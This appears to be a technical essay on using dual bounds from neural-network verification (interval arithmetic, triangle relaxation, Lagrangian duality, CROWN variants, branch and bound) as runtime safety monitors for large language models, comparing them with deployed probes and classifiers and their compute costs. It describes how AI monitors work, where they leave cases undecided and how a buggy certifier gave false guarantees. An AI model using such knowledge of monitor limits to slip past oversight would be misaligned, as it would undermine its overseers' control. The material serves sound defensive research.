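# Dual Bounds from Optimization as Runtime Safety Monitors for Large AI Models

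## What a runtime monitor does and where a worst-case bound could help

A runtime monitor is a procedure that runs alongside a deployed system and raises an alarm, blocks an action or escalates the case when a check fails. Engineers have long built such monitors into aircraft, spacecraft and vehicles, and companies that run large AI models now attach them to their products. Most of these AI monitors are classifiers trained on examples to score each request. Optimization theory offers a different kind of evidence, the dual bound, which is a number that a network's output provably never exceeds for any input in a given set. These bounds come from mixed-integer programming, which handles yes-or-no choices together with continuous quantities and can describe many neural networks exactly. A dual bound holds even if the computation stops early. Whether anyone can make these bounds tight enough,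 with little enough computation, to monitor a large model depends first on what the monitor must check.

### Networks, transformers and scores

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write this as

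ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ zᵢ + bᵢ,  zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0),

where z₁ is the input and the last ẑ is the output. Training fixes the weights Wᵢ and the constants bᵢ. The values zᵢ, called activations, come out fresh for every input. The function max(·, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A large language model is usually a transformer, a network that works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token is turned into a list of numbers and passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, as an average whose weights depend on the content of the tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately with a small layered network. After the last block, the model scores every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Manohararajah and Thangarasa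 (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, count the multiply-and-add operations needed for one new token as P + 2·n_L·n_H·d_h·L. Here P is the number of the model's weights, n_L the number of layers, n_H the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), d_h their width and L the number of tokens so far. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with about 16,000 tokens of context, the weights account for 1.72 billion operations and attention for another 1.88 billion. One trip through all the blocks is called a forward pass, and it is a convenient unit for measuring how much computation a monitor needs.

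*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) divides a runtime check into instrumentation, which measures something about the system, and the monitor proper, which compares the measurement with a fixed criterion and returns a verdict. In a language model, the measurement often comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind that flag a request when σ(f(X) + b) > τ, where X is the activations, f is the probe, b is a constant, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. An operator also needs a rule for combining the scores of many tokens or steps into one decision (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*).

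None of this measures harm directly. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) observe that a car's camera system cannot look up whether a pedestrian is really in the road, so its monitor has to rely on indirect signs. A harm score is also an indirect sign, so a proof about the score has the same weakness.

### What is still unknown when the input is in hand

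When a request reaches a deployed model, the operator has the whole input and the model is about to process it anyway, so the operator can compute the probe's score directly. Proving that the score is below some limit would take more computation and provide less information. A bound is worth computing only when the specification (the quantity to bound and the limit it must not cross) covers cases that nobody has run. These cases form the admissible set. There are several candidates for this set, and a bound's prospects differ greatly among them.

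The classic use of a worst-case bound is to cover all inputs near the one received. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, call a classifier's answer on an input v robust if every input within distance ε of v gets the same answer. Wong and Kolter used this test to detect attacks. Suppose an attacker has changed a clean image's label by altering each pixel by at most ε. The altered image cannot pass the test, because the clean image lies within ε of it and has a different label. The operator sees only the altered image, and running the network on it, however often, does not reveal the clean one.

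Text fits this scheme less well. The paraphrases of a prompt do not form a ball of fixed radius, so someone must first specify which rewordings count. If the list is short, running the model on every entry makes a bound unnecessary. If ten words in a prompt have five options each, there are 5¹⁰ versions, nearly ten million, and a single bound that covers them all becomes attractive, although it still would not cover rewordings missing from the list.

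Noise in the activations is a narrower unknown. Computers round at each step, so a network's actual outputs differ slightly from those exact arithmetic would give, and this error may not shrink as two inputs get closer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) therefore adds a separate bound on how far the rounded outputs can stray from the exact ones. The worst case is easy to compute when noise enters just where a linear probe reads. Let the probe compute w·h + b from activations h, and let noise move h by any vector of length at most ε. The largest possible score is w·h + b + ε‖w‖, so the operator can cover the noise by lowering the threshold by ε‖w‖, which adds no computation at runtime. Noise that enters forty layers earlier is much harder to bound, since every layer in between can amplify it.

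Every monitor of live text has to score a conversation before the rest of it has been generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. A bound over all possible endings would probably be useless even if it were exact, because almost any conversation could in principle continue into dangerous text, and the alarm would nearly always sound. A useful admissible set would have to contain only endings the model is at all likely to write, so defining it requires probabilities.

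Worst-case bounds suit a controlled machine better. Cheng and colleagues consider a car whose camera system processes ten frames a second. If the system loses an obstacle at time t and the monitor notices at t + Δ, the car may by then have moved too far for full braking to prevent a collision. The positions and speeds that the car can reach within Δ depend largely on its mechanics, so engineers can specify the admissible set with some confidence. A bound over that set could give warning while the car can still brake in time.

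### Clear, alarm or undecided

Write f for the monitored quantity, τ for the threshold and v* for the largest value of f on the admissible set. The specification holds if v* ≤ τ. The monitor seldom has v* itself, but it may have a lower bound L and an upper bound U, with L ≤ v* ≤ U. Then:

- if U ≤ τ, the specification holds and the monitor clears the case;
- if L > τ, a violation exists and the monitor confirms the alarm;
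- otherwise the case is undecided.

The value of f at any member of the set is a lower bound on its maximum over the set, so lower bounds take little computation. The current input is usually a member, so an ordinary score-and-threshold monitor already provides L, and a search for worse inputs can raise it. The dual bound provides the upper bound, U. It comes from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the original allows and more, so its maximum is at least as high.

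Suppose τ is 10 and v* is 7. With U = 9, the monitor clears the case. With U = 14, it cannot clear the case even though v* is below τ, because U exceeds v* by 7. If v* is instead 11, any valid U is at least 11, however crude the method used to compute it, so the monitor never clears the case.

A method is sound if it never claims to prove a false property. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer when given enough time. A miss is a violation that the monitor lets through, and a false alarm is an alarm on a case that satisfies the specification. A sound but loose bound leaves cases undecided and causes false alarms, but it causes no misses as long as the operator does not let undecided cases through. The operator can block those cases, which causes some false alarms, or send them to a slower check, which adds computing time.

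Wong and Kolter claim zero false negatives for their detector in this sense, but note that it may flag normal inputs and that the network can still be wrong about an input that passes. For a handwritten-digit classifier that they trained using the bound, the provable error stayed below 5.8% for all changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. This shows that a sound detector can avoid raising too many alarms, at least on a small network built for the purpose.

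A method that is sound in theory can still give false guarantees if its code has a bug. Tobler and colleagues examined an earlier certifier, a program that declares individual outputs robust, and found a bug in how it computed its bounds. They rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. For 8,682 of the images it had certified, they constructed a nearby image that changed the classifier's answer.

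Deployed classifiers already sort cases three ways. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe, clear requests that score below the lower one, flag those above the upper one, and send the rest to a language model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest the same division into harmless, harmful and unsure. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation data, so a request that the probe clears may still be harmful. The rule for bounds also sorts cases three ways, but a case that a sound bound clears cannot violate the specification. The specification may still fail to capture the harm.

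False alarms add up when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and 64% over twenty, if the checks err independently. Proven clearances remain true however many checks are run, but if a loose bound leaves one check in twenty undecided, the chance of at least one undecided check grows in the same way. Such interruptions can disrupt users' work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the company's misalignment monitor pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task run through the API stops.

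### What "cheap" means

Several companies have published how much compute or time their monitors need. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the compute for Anthropic's first classifiers, separate language models that screened prompts and replies, starting from the number of tokens each one reads and writes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the overall compute for a later system by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, which runs a linear probe on all traffic and a separate classifier only on exchanges the probe flags. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the running time of a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Reflection AI's model Beam. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every sampled token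 and escalate concerns to automated investigators that use more compute.

| Monitor | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% more compute | Anthropic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | about 1% more compute | Anthropic |
| Gemini probe alone | under 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor | Kramár and colleagues |
| Gemini probe, deferring to Gemini 2.5 Flash when unsure | about 1/50 of Flash on every request | Kramár and colleagues |
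| Beam probe on a shared processor, 64 users | 4.8% less output per second | Alfano and colleagues |
| Beam probe on its own extra processor, 64 users | 0.6% less output per second | Alfano and colleagues |
| OpenAI's multi-stage monitoring | about 20% of the compute it monitors | OpenAI |

The rows use different measures, so they can be compared only roughly. Probes need little computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. By the same rule of thumb, the guarded model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent. Probes can still add delay, however. In the test on Beam, users received text only after the probe had scored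 it, and on a shared processor the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

OpenAI's 20% figure is an average over widely varying training and evaluation workloads, and it covers investigators that read tool actions and whole sequences of activity. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it extended such monitoring to all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost". Some operators evidently accept far more than 1% when they judge the risk high enough.

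These figures can be used to estimate how much compute a bound could use. In their work on re-using representations, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute for a two-stage monitor as C₁ + f·C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute per input for each stage and f is the fraction of harmless inputs that reach the second stage. In Anthropic's newer system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. If a bound replaced the second stage, each forward pass's worth of work would add about 5.5% to the compute needed to run the model, and four passes would add 22%, close to the overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers. A single extra pass on every request would add 100%. Wong and Kolter's bound needs one backward pass, which takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass, plus considerably more work beforehand to bound every intermediate activation. A bound through a whole large model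 would therefore far exceed the published overheads if it ran on all traffic, but might fit within them if a lighter check first narrowed the traffic to a twentieth.

A monitor also has limited time to compute a bound. A check that holds back each token until it finishes must run in milliseconds, and the camera system in the car allows a tenth of a second per frame. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, so a bound that takes ten seconds could be fast enough there, though it would be far too slow for the car.

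## How a dual bound on a neural network is computed

To clear a case, a monitor needs an upper bound on the worst case over the admissible set S:

v* = max f(x) over all x in S.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) treats verification as a maximization of this kind, searching for the largest violation of the specification. Many other papers minimize a safety margin and look for a lower bound above zero. Changing the sign of f turns one problem into the other, so everything below uses maximization.

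The maximization is hard because a network is not a convex function. Gradient methods can stop at a point that is only locally the highest, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so the known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with two neurons is enough to show how the bounds work:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1.

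The two ReLUs have inputs y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs h₁ and h₂. If both inputs are positive, f = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, f equals that input, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, f = 0. So v* = 2. With an alarm threshold of τ = 2.5, the case is safe, and the question is which methods can prove it.

### An exact encoding with yes-or-no variables

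Every method starts from a range l ≤ y ≤ u for the input of each ReLU. The simplest way to get one is interval arithmetic, which finds the largest possible y by setting each input with a positive weight to its upper end and each input with a negative weight to its lower end. Here both y's lie in [−2, 2], so each h is at most 2 and f is at most 4, which is the interval bound. It is loose because it adds the two maxima, which cannot occur together since y₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and y₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1.

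The range also determines how much of the network is really nonlinear. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged and h = y. If u ≤ 0, then h = 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can have either sign, needs anything more. For those neurons, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with four linear constraints:

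h ≥ 0,  h ≥ y,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ y − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ y, which together with h ≥ y gives h = y. Since h cannot be negative, y cannot be either. When a = 0, the third constraint forces h = 0, and h ≥ y then gives y ≤ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce h = max(0, y) exactly. A problem with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program. Given enough time, a general solver would return 2 for the example.

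The running time depends heavily on l and u. Tjeng and colleagues tested whether changes of at most 0.1 per pixel could alter the answers of a handwritten-digit classifier. When they computed the ranges over the allowed changes only, the solver averaged 0.08 seconds and about two subproblems per image. When they computed the ranges over all valid images instead, it averaged 56 seconds and about 650 subproblems. Narrow ranges fix the sign of many ReLU inputs in advance, and a neuron whose sign is fixed needs no yes-or-no variable. To save time, Tjeng and colleagues first tried interval arithmetic on each neuron and used a slower, tighter method only if the sign was still undetermined.

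### Relaxing the yes-or-no variables

Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 relaxes the problem, so the maximum cannot decrease. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which is far easier to solve.

The variable a can then be eliminated. The constraint h ≤ u·a requires a ≥ h/u. Because l is negative, h ≤ y − l(1 − a) requires a ≤ (y − l − h)/(−l). A suitable a exists only if the first limit is no larger than the second:

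h/u ≤ (y − l − h)/(−l).

Multiplying out gives −l·h ≤ u(y − l) − u·h, and collecting the terms in h gives

h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

This line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ y, it encloses a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation.

In the example, the line is h ≤ y/2 + 1. Adding the inequalities for the two ReLUs gives f ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The linear program reaches 3 at x = (1, 0), where both y's equal 1 and the relaxation allows h = 1.5 for each ReLU, with a = ¾. At that point each ReLU in the real network outputs 1, so f = 2. The triangle bound is tighter than the interval bound, but 3 is still above the threshold, so the case stays undecided.

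### Multipliers and weak duality

A linear-programming solver can find the 3, but such solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). Lagrangian duality is another way to compute the same number. It removes the constraints that link one layer to the next and adds to the objective the amount by which each is violated, weighted by a multiplier.

The constraints to remove in the example are y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. With multipliers μ₁ and μ₂, the dual function is

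D(μ) = max [ max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂) + μ₁(x₁ + x₂ − y₁) + μ₂(x₁ − x₂ − y₂) ],

where x ranges over S and each y ranges over [−2, 2] independently of x.

For every choice of multipliers μ, D(μ) is an upper bound on v*. This property is called weak duality. When y₁ and y₂ are the values that the network computes from an x in S, both added terms are zero, so the expression in brackets equals f(x). The maximization includes these points for every x in S, along with many combinations of x and y that the network could never produce, so its result is at least v*. Because the bound holds for any μ, the multipliers can come from a careful optimization, an optimization stopped early, a guess or another network's prediction.

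D is also easy to compute, because once the linking constraints are gone the problem falls apart into small pieces. One piece maximizes a linear function of x over the box. Each of the others involves a single y, and since max(0, y) − μy consists of two straight segments, its maximum lies at −2, 0 or 2. Working these out gives

D(μ) = |μ₁ + μ₂| + |μ₁ − μ₂| + max(2μ₁, 0, 2 − 2μ₁) + max(2μ₂, 0, 2 − 2μ₂).

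The first two terms come from x and the last two from the ReLUs. Each multiplier is also the slope of a line laid over its ReLU, and the corresponding term in D is the minimum height the line needs at y = 0 so that it doesn't fall below the ReLU anywhere in the range.

| Multipliers | Line over each ReLU | Term from x | Terms from the ReLUs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | h ≤ 2 | 0 | 2 + 2 | 4 |
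| (½, ½) | h ≤ y/2 + 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | h ≤ y + 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 | 6 |

Setting the multipliers to zero ignores the link between x and y, so it gives the interval bound. The guess (1, 1) gives a looser bound that is still valid.

No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 3. At x = (1, 0), if each y is 2 with weight ¾ and −2 with weight ¼, its average is 1, as the network requires, so the multiplier terms average to zero for every μ. The average of max(0, y) is 1.5 for each ReLU, or 3 in total. D(μ) is a maximum over a set that includes all these points, so it is at least the average of the values there. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks in general, the best multipliers give exactly the bound of the triangle relaxation.

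The ranges [l, u] have to stay in the dual problem. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues point out in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) that without them the dual is unlikely to give any finite bound. In the example it would never give one, because max(0, y) − μy stays finite as y grows without limit only if μ ≥ 1, and as y falls without limit only if μ ≤ 0, and no μ satisfies both conditions.

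Jordan and colleagues also replace the separate ranges with zonotopes, shapes that capture some of the dependence between neurons. In the example, the pairs (y₁, y₂) that the network can produce form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Restricting y to this diamond gives a bound of 2 even when the multipliers are zero, because no point in the diamond has both y₁ and y₂ large. But evaluating the dual exactly is NP-hard for zonotopes in many dimensions, so Jordan and colleagues split the neurons into small groups, such as pairs, and bound each group separately.

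Anyone who has the network's weights, the ranges and the multipliers can check a bound by evaluating D once, without repeating the search for the multipliers. A bound together with the data for this check is called a certificate. In a deeper network, the certificate must also include proofs of the ranges. Errors in the program that evaluates D can still invalidate the result, as happened with the certifier that Tobler and colleagues examined.

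### Improving the multipliers and stopping at any time

D is a convex function of the multipliers, so a simple descent method can search for multipliers that give a low bound. The points that attained the maximum in D determine the direction of each step. At the starting multipliers (0, 0), the ReLU pieces reach their maximum at y = 2. Every x gives the x piece the same value there, so we can pick x = (1, 0), which would produce y = 1. The two values of y differ by 1 on each neuron, and the step raises both multipliers in proportion to that difference. With a step size of ¼, the multipliers go to (¼, ¼) and then to (½, ½), and the bound falls from 4 to 3.5 to 3. Another step of the same size can overshoot to (¾, ¾), where the bound is 4.5. The overshoot does no harm, because all four bounds are valid and the program keeps the smallest.

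Dvijotham and colleagues call their method "anytime" for this reason. An operator with a fixed deadline can stop the search when time runs out and use the best bound so far. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) note that most linear-programming approaches to the relaxed problem return a valid bound only once they have solved it completely, and that the dual simplex method, which produces bounds along the way, is very slow per step.

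For a network with many layers, Dvijotham and colleagues use multipliers μ to weight the linear steps that compute each y from the previous layer's h, and multipliers λ to weight the steps from y to h. The dual then splits into one small problem for each neuron and one for the input. The input problem only requires that a linear function be easy to maximize over S, which is true when S is a box, a ball, or a set in which an attacker may alter at most k of the inputs. The method also covers smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, because each neuron's problem still has a single variable.

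Bunel and colleagues use fewer multipliers, in a method called Lagrangian decomposition. They give each y two copies, one in the layer that produces it and one in the layer that uses it, and place multipliers only on the requirement that the two copies be equal. The relaxed ReLU stays inside one of the pieces, where it can be handled exactly. The dual function D in the example has this form, since its multipliers weight only the difference between the copies of y.

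Keeping the ReLU inside a piece means there is no separate multiplier for it that could be chosen badly. The earlier dual, as Bunel and colleagues write it, has an extra multiplier λ for each ReLU in the example. With μ = (½, ½) and λ = 1 for both ReLUs, that dual also gives 3. With the same μ and λ = 0, it gives 7, because h and y are then no longer linked. The decomposition gives 3 from μ alone. Bunel and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks in general, their bound is at least as tight as the earlier one for the same μ, whatever λ is. The two duals give the same bound at their best multipliers, so the decomposition's advantage is that it reaches a good bound sooner, which matters most to a monitor that has to stop early.

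### CROWN: one backward pass

Even a few dozen descent steps may be too many for a live system. The fastest widely used methods take no descent steps and compute a good set of multipliers directly from the network. The best known is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Wong and Kolter's bound belongs to the same family, known as bound propagation.

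CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines:

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

CROWN then works backward from the output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's h's. To get an upper bound, CROWN replaces h with its upper line where the weight is positive and with its lower line where the weight is negative. This bounds the output from above by a linear function of the y's in that layer. Since the y's are linear in the previous layer's h's, CROWN can repeat the replacement there, and so on down to the input. The result is a linear function of x that is never below f on S.

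In the example, both weights are +1, so both ReLUs get the upper line, and f ≤ y₁/2 + 1 + y₂/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2. The last step is to maximize this over the box. As with noise at a linear probe, the maximum of a·x within ε of a centre x₀ is a·x₀ + ε‖a‖, where the norm depends on the distance used to define S. For a box, the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Here x₀ = 0, ε = 1 and a = (1, 0), so the maximum of a·x is 1 and the bound is 1 + 2 = 3.

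This backward pass computes multipliers. The multipliers λ are the coefficients on a layer's h's. Multiplying each one by the slope of the chosen line gives μ, the coefficients on the y's, and multiplying μ by the transposed weight matrix gives λ for the layer before. In the example, λ = (1, 1) becomes μ = (½, ½), which becomes (1, 0) on the input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) brought the line-based and dual methods into one framework, and *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) shows explicitly that one pass of a method like CROWN evaluates the dual at one particular point. This point is usually not the best one, but it is in the example, because an upper bound on a sum of ReLUs uses only the upper lines, whose slopes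 are fixed.

Before the final pass, CROWN must compute l and u for every hidden neuron, which is most of the computation. It works layer by layer, bounding each hidden neuron from above and below as if it were the output. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the total time as proportional to m²n³. Their 2018 program could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

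Interval arithmetic computes these ranges faster but loses information at every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) show why in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, using the same y₁ and y₂. A neuron in the next layer that adds them computes 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. To divide the computation between two GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval ranges for some hidden neurons and CROWN for the rest. The final bounds moved by about 2.5 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by 750 or more in one with six such layers. All the bounds remained valid.

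### α-CROWN: adjusting the lower lines

The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, and it affects the bound when a later layer subtracts a ReLU's output or when the monitor needs a lower limit on f. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, u = |l| = 2, so α = 1 for both neurons. The lower bound is then f ≥ y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2, although f is never negative, so minimizing the area for each neuron does not guarantee a good bound for the whole network.

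Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as variables and improve them by gradient steps, moving any slope that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest end. This method is now called α-CROWN. For the example, the lower bound as a function of the slopes is

−(α₁ + α₂) − |α₁ − α₂|.

Starting from slopes of (1, 1), a step of size ½ leads to (½, ½) and a bound of −1. A second step leads to (0, 0) and a bound of 0, which is exact. The slopes act as dual variables, so every setting in [0, 1] gives a valid bound and the search can stop after any step.

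The best slopes give the same bound as the linear program when the ranges are fixed. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses ranges from an earlier, cruder calculation. The ranges for hidden layers also come from bound propagation and depend on slopes in earlier layers, so a gradient step can narrow them and tighten the relaxation. A linear-programming solver has to keep the ranges fixed because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Xu and colleagues report that their method is still ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

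The extra slopes take up memory. If every hidden neuron had its own set of slopes for its own bound, the number of variables would grow with the square of both the network's depth and width, so programs often share slopes within a layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that, once branching begins, the slopes take up more GPU memory than the network's weights.

### Branch and bound

All the methods so far give a bound of 3 for the example, and by the argument with averages, better multipliers will not lower it. Branch and bound can lower it by dividing the admissible set into parts. It bounds each part, drops those whose bounds fall below the threshold, and divides the others again. The bound for the whole set is the largest bound among the parts. The procedure ends when it has dropped every part or found an actual violation in one.

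Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input is especially effective, because the ReLU is linear on each side and needs no relaxation there. Split the example on y₁ first. Where y₁ < 0, only the second ReLU contributes, so f = h₂ ≤ 2 and the part is clear. Where y₁ ≥ 0, f = y₁ + h₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives

f ≤ y₁ + y₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

That bound is still above 2.5, so we split this part on the sign of y₂. Where y₂ ≥ 0, f = 2x₁ ≤ 2. Where y₂ < 0, f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The three final parts, called leaves, all have a bound of 2, which is below 2.5, so the monitor can clear the case. The network outputs 2 at x = (1, 0), so the bound is exact.

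A program can also divide the range of an input. In the example, cutting the range of x₂ at zero lowers the CROWN bound from 3 to about 2.67, and cutting it into four equal pieces lowers the bound to 2.4, which is enough. This works well with two inputs, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so most programs split on neurons for images. With n unstable neurons there may be up to 2ⁿ leaves, so success depends on the program clearing most parts long before it has fixed the sign of every neuron.

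The order of the splits also matters. Trying every neuron would take too long, so programs estimate which split would help most. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains how leading programs get this estimate from the dual, whose objective is a sum with a separate term for each neuron. Some programs then run bound propagation on the few most promising neurons before choosing one. In the example, each upper line lies 1 above the ReLU at y = 0, and both neurons add the same amount to the bound, so either is a reasonable first choice.

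### β-CROWN: multipliers for the splits

Plain CROWN uses a split only to make the chosen ReLU linear. It does not enforce the split condition when it maximizes over x, which can make the bound much looser. In the part of the example where y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, adding the two conditions gives 2x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ cannot be positive. If another neuron depends on x₁, CROWN would still allow x₁ = 1 when bounding that neuron, because it maximizes over the whole box.

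Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restore the conditions with one more set of multipliers, β ≥ 0. To bound x₁ from above where both y's are at most 0, maximize

x₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂

over the box. At every point that satisfies the conditions, the added terms are zero or positive, so the result is a valid upper bound for any β ≥ 0. With β = (0, 0) it is the CROWN answer, 1. With β = (½, ½) the expression is zero everywhere and the bound is 0, which is exact. With β = (1, 1) the bound is 1 again. The sign restriction is necessary here, because a condition such as y₁ ≤ 0 limits y₁ on one side only. Wang and colleagues carry these terms through the backward pass and improve α and β together by gradient steps. With fixed ranges and the best α and β, the bound equals that of the linear program with all the split conditions included.

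The program can also use the β multipliers to detect parts that contain no points. Suppose a third ReLU has the input x₁ − ½, and branching reaches the combination y₁ ≤ 0, y₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − ½ ≥ 0. No x satisfies all three conditions. If the third condition has multiplier β₃ and the first two have β₃/2 each, the added terms sum to −β₃/2, so raising β₃ lowers the upper bound without limit, and the program can discard the part. Xu and colleagues had shown that without such a check, branching with bound propagation is incomplete, because impossible combinations can keep it from reaching an answer even when every sign is fixed. They therefore ran a linear-programming solver whenever the faster method could make no further progress.

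Replacing that solver made the computation much faster. Wang and colleagues compared programs on three small classifiers of colour images, with 100 properties for each and a limit of one hour per property. On the network called Base, an older one that solved a linear program for every part took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN, which also had a better rule for choosing splits, took 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It examined about 208,000 parts on average, at roughly half a millisecond each, while the older program examined about 1,000, at more than two seconds each. The gain comes from bounding many parts at once on a GPU.

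Later work has kept this design and tried to make each split more effective. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the standard approach of leading verifiers is to combine bound propagation with branch and bound and optimize α and β together. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) adds a fast step that uses linear constraints to shrink the domain and narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. In the part of the example where both y's are negative, a step like this would halve the box, since x₁ must be negative there.

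Branch and bound can stop early too, because the largest bound among the remaining parts is valid at every stage. In the example, stopping after the first split would leave a bound of 3, which is correct but not enough to clear the case. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN with a time limit. On one small digit classifier, CROWN alone proved 15.8% of 1,000 test images robust. Branching raised this to 72.7%, taking 7 seconds per image on average, and an attack showed that no method could exceed 73.2%. On a residual network for colour images, CROWN alone proved 24.1% and the upper limit was 24.8%, so branching could add at most 0.7 percentage points.

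## Why the bounds overshoot on ReLU networks

Branching can make up for a loose bound, but it took seconds per image even on Wang and colleagues' small digit classifier. A monitor with less time needs a tighter bound before branching starts, so the source of the looseness matters.

### Where the looseness comes from

In the two-neuron example, the triangle relaxation gives 3 instead of 2. Under the relaxation, each ReLU's output at x = (1, 0) can be as high as the average of its outputs at y = 2 and y = −2, with weights of ¾ and ¼. However, y₁ equals 2 only at x = (1, 1) and −2 only at x = (−1, −1), and with these weights the two points average to (½, ½), not (1, 0). For y₂, the points average to (½, −½). The triangle constrains each neuron only through its own y, so it permits a combination of averages that no single mixture of inputs could produce.

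*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this geometric loss, meaning that the bound has to hold on a larger region than the network can reach. It distinguishes this from functional loss, which occurs when the linear bound is not the best one for the region. When each neuron has its own range, α-CROWN has no functional loss in a layer once it has found the best slopes, so any remaining loss there is geometric.

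The ranges are also usually wider than necessary. The triangle's upper line is furthest above the ReLU at y = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). This gap is 1 for a range of [−2, 2] and 2 for [−4, 4]. If a cruder calculation had given both neurons in the example the wider range, the bound would be x₁ + 4, or 5 at worst. De Palma and colleagues note that because every hidden neuron needs its own range, programs typically compute the ranges by quick bound propagation and reserve slower methods for the output.

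Errors also build up from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer has a ReLU with input y₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5. Since h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, this neuron is always off. But the triangle bound on h₁ + h₂ is 3, which makes the upper bound on y₃ 0.5. The program therefore treats the neuron as unstable, and its relaxed output can reach 0.5 although the real output is always 0. This widens the computed range of any later neuron that uses the output.

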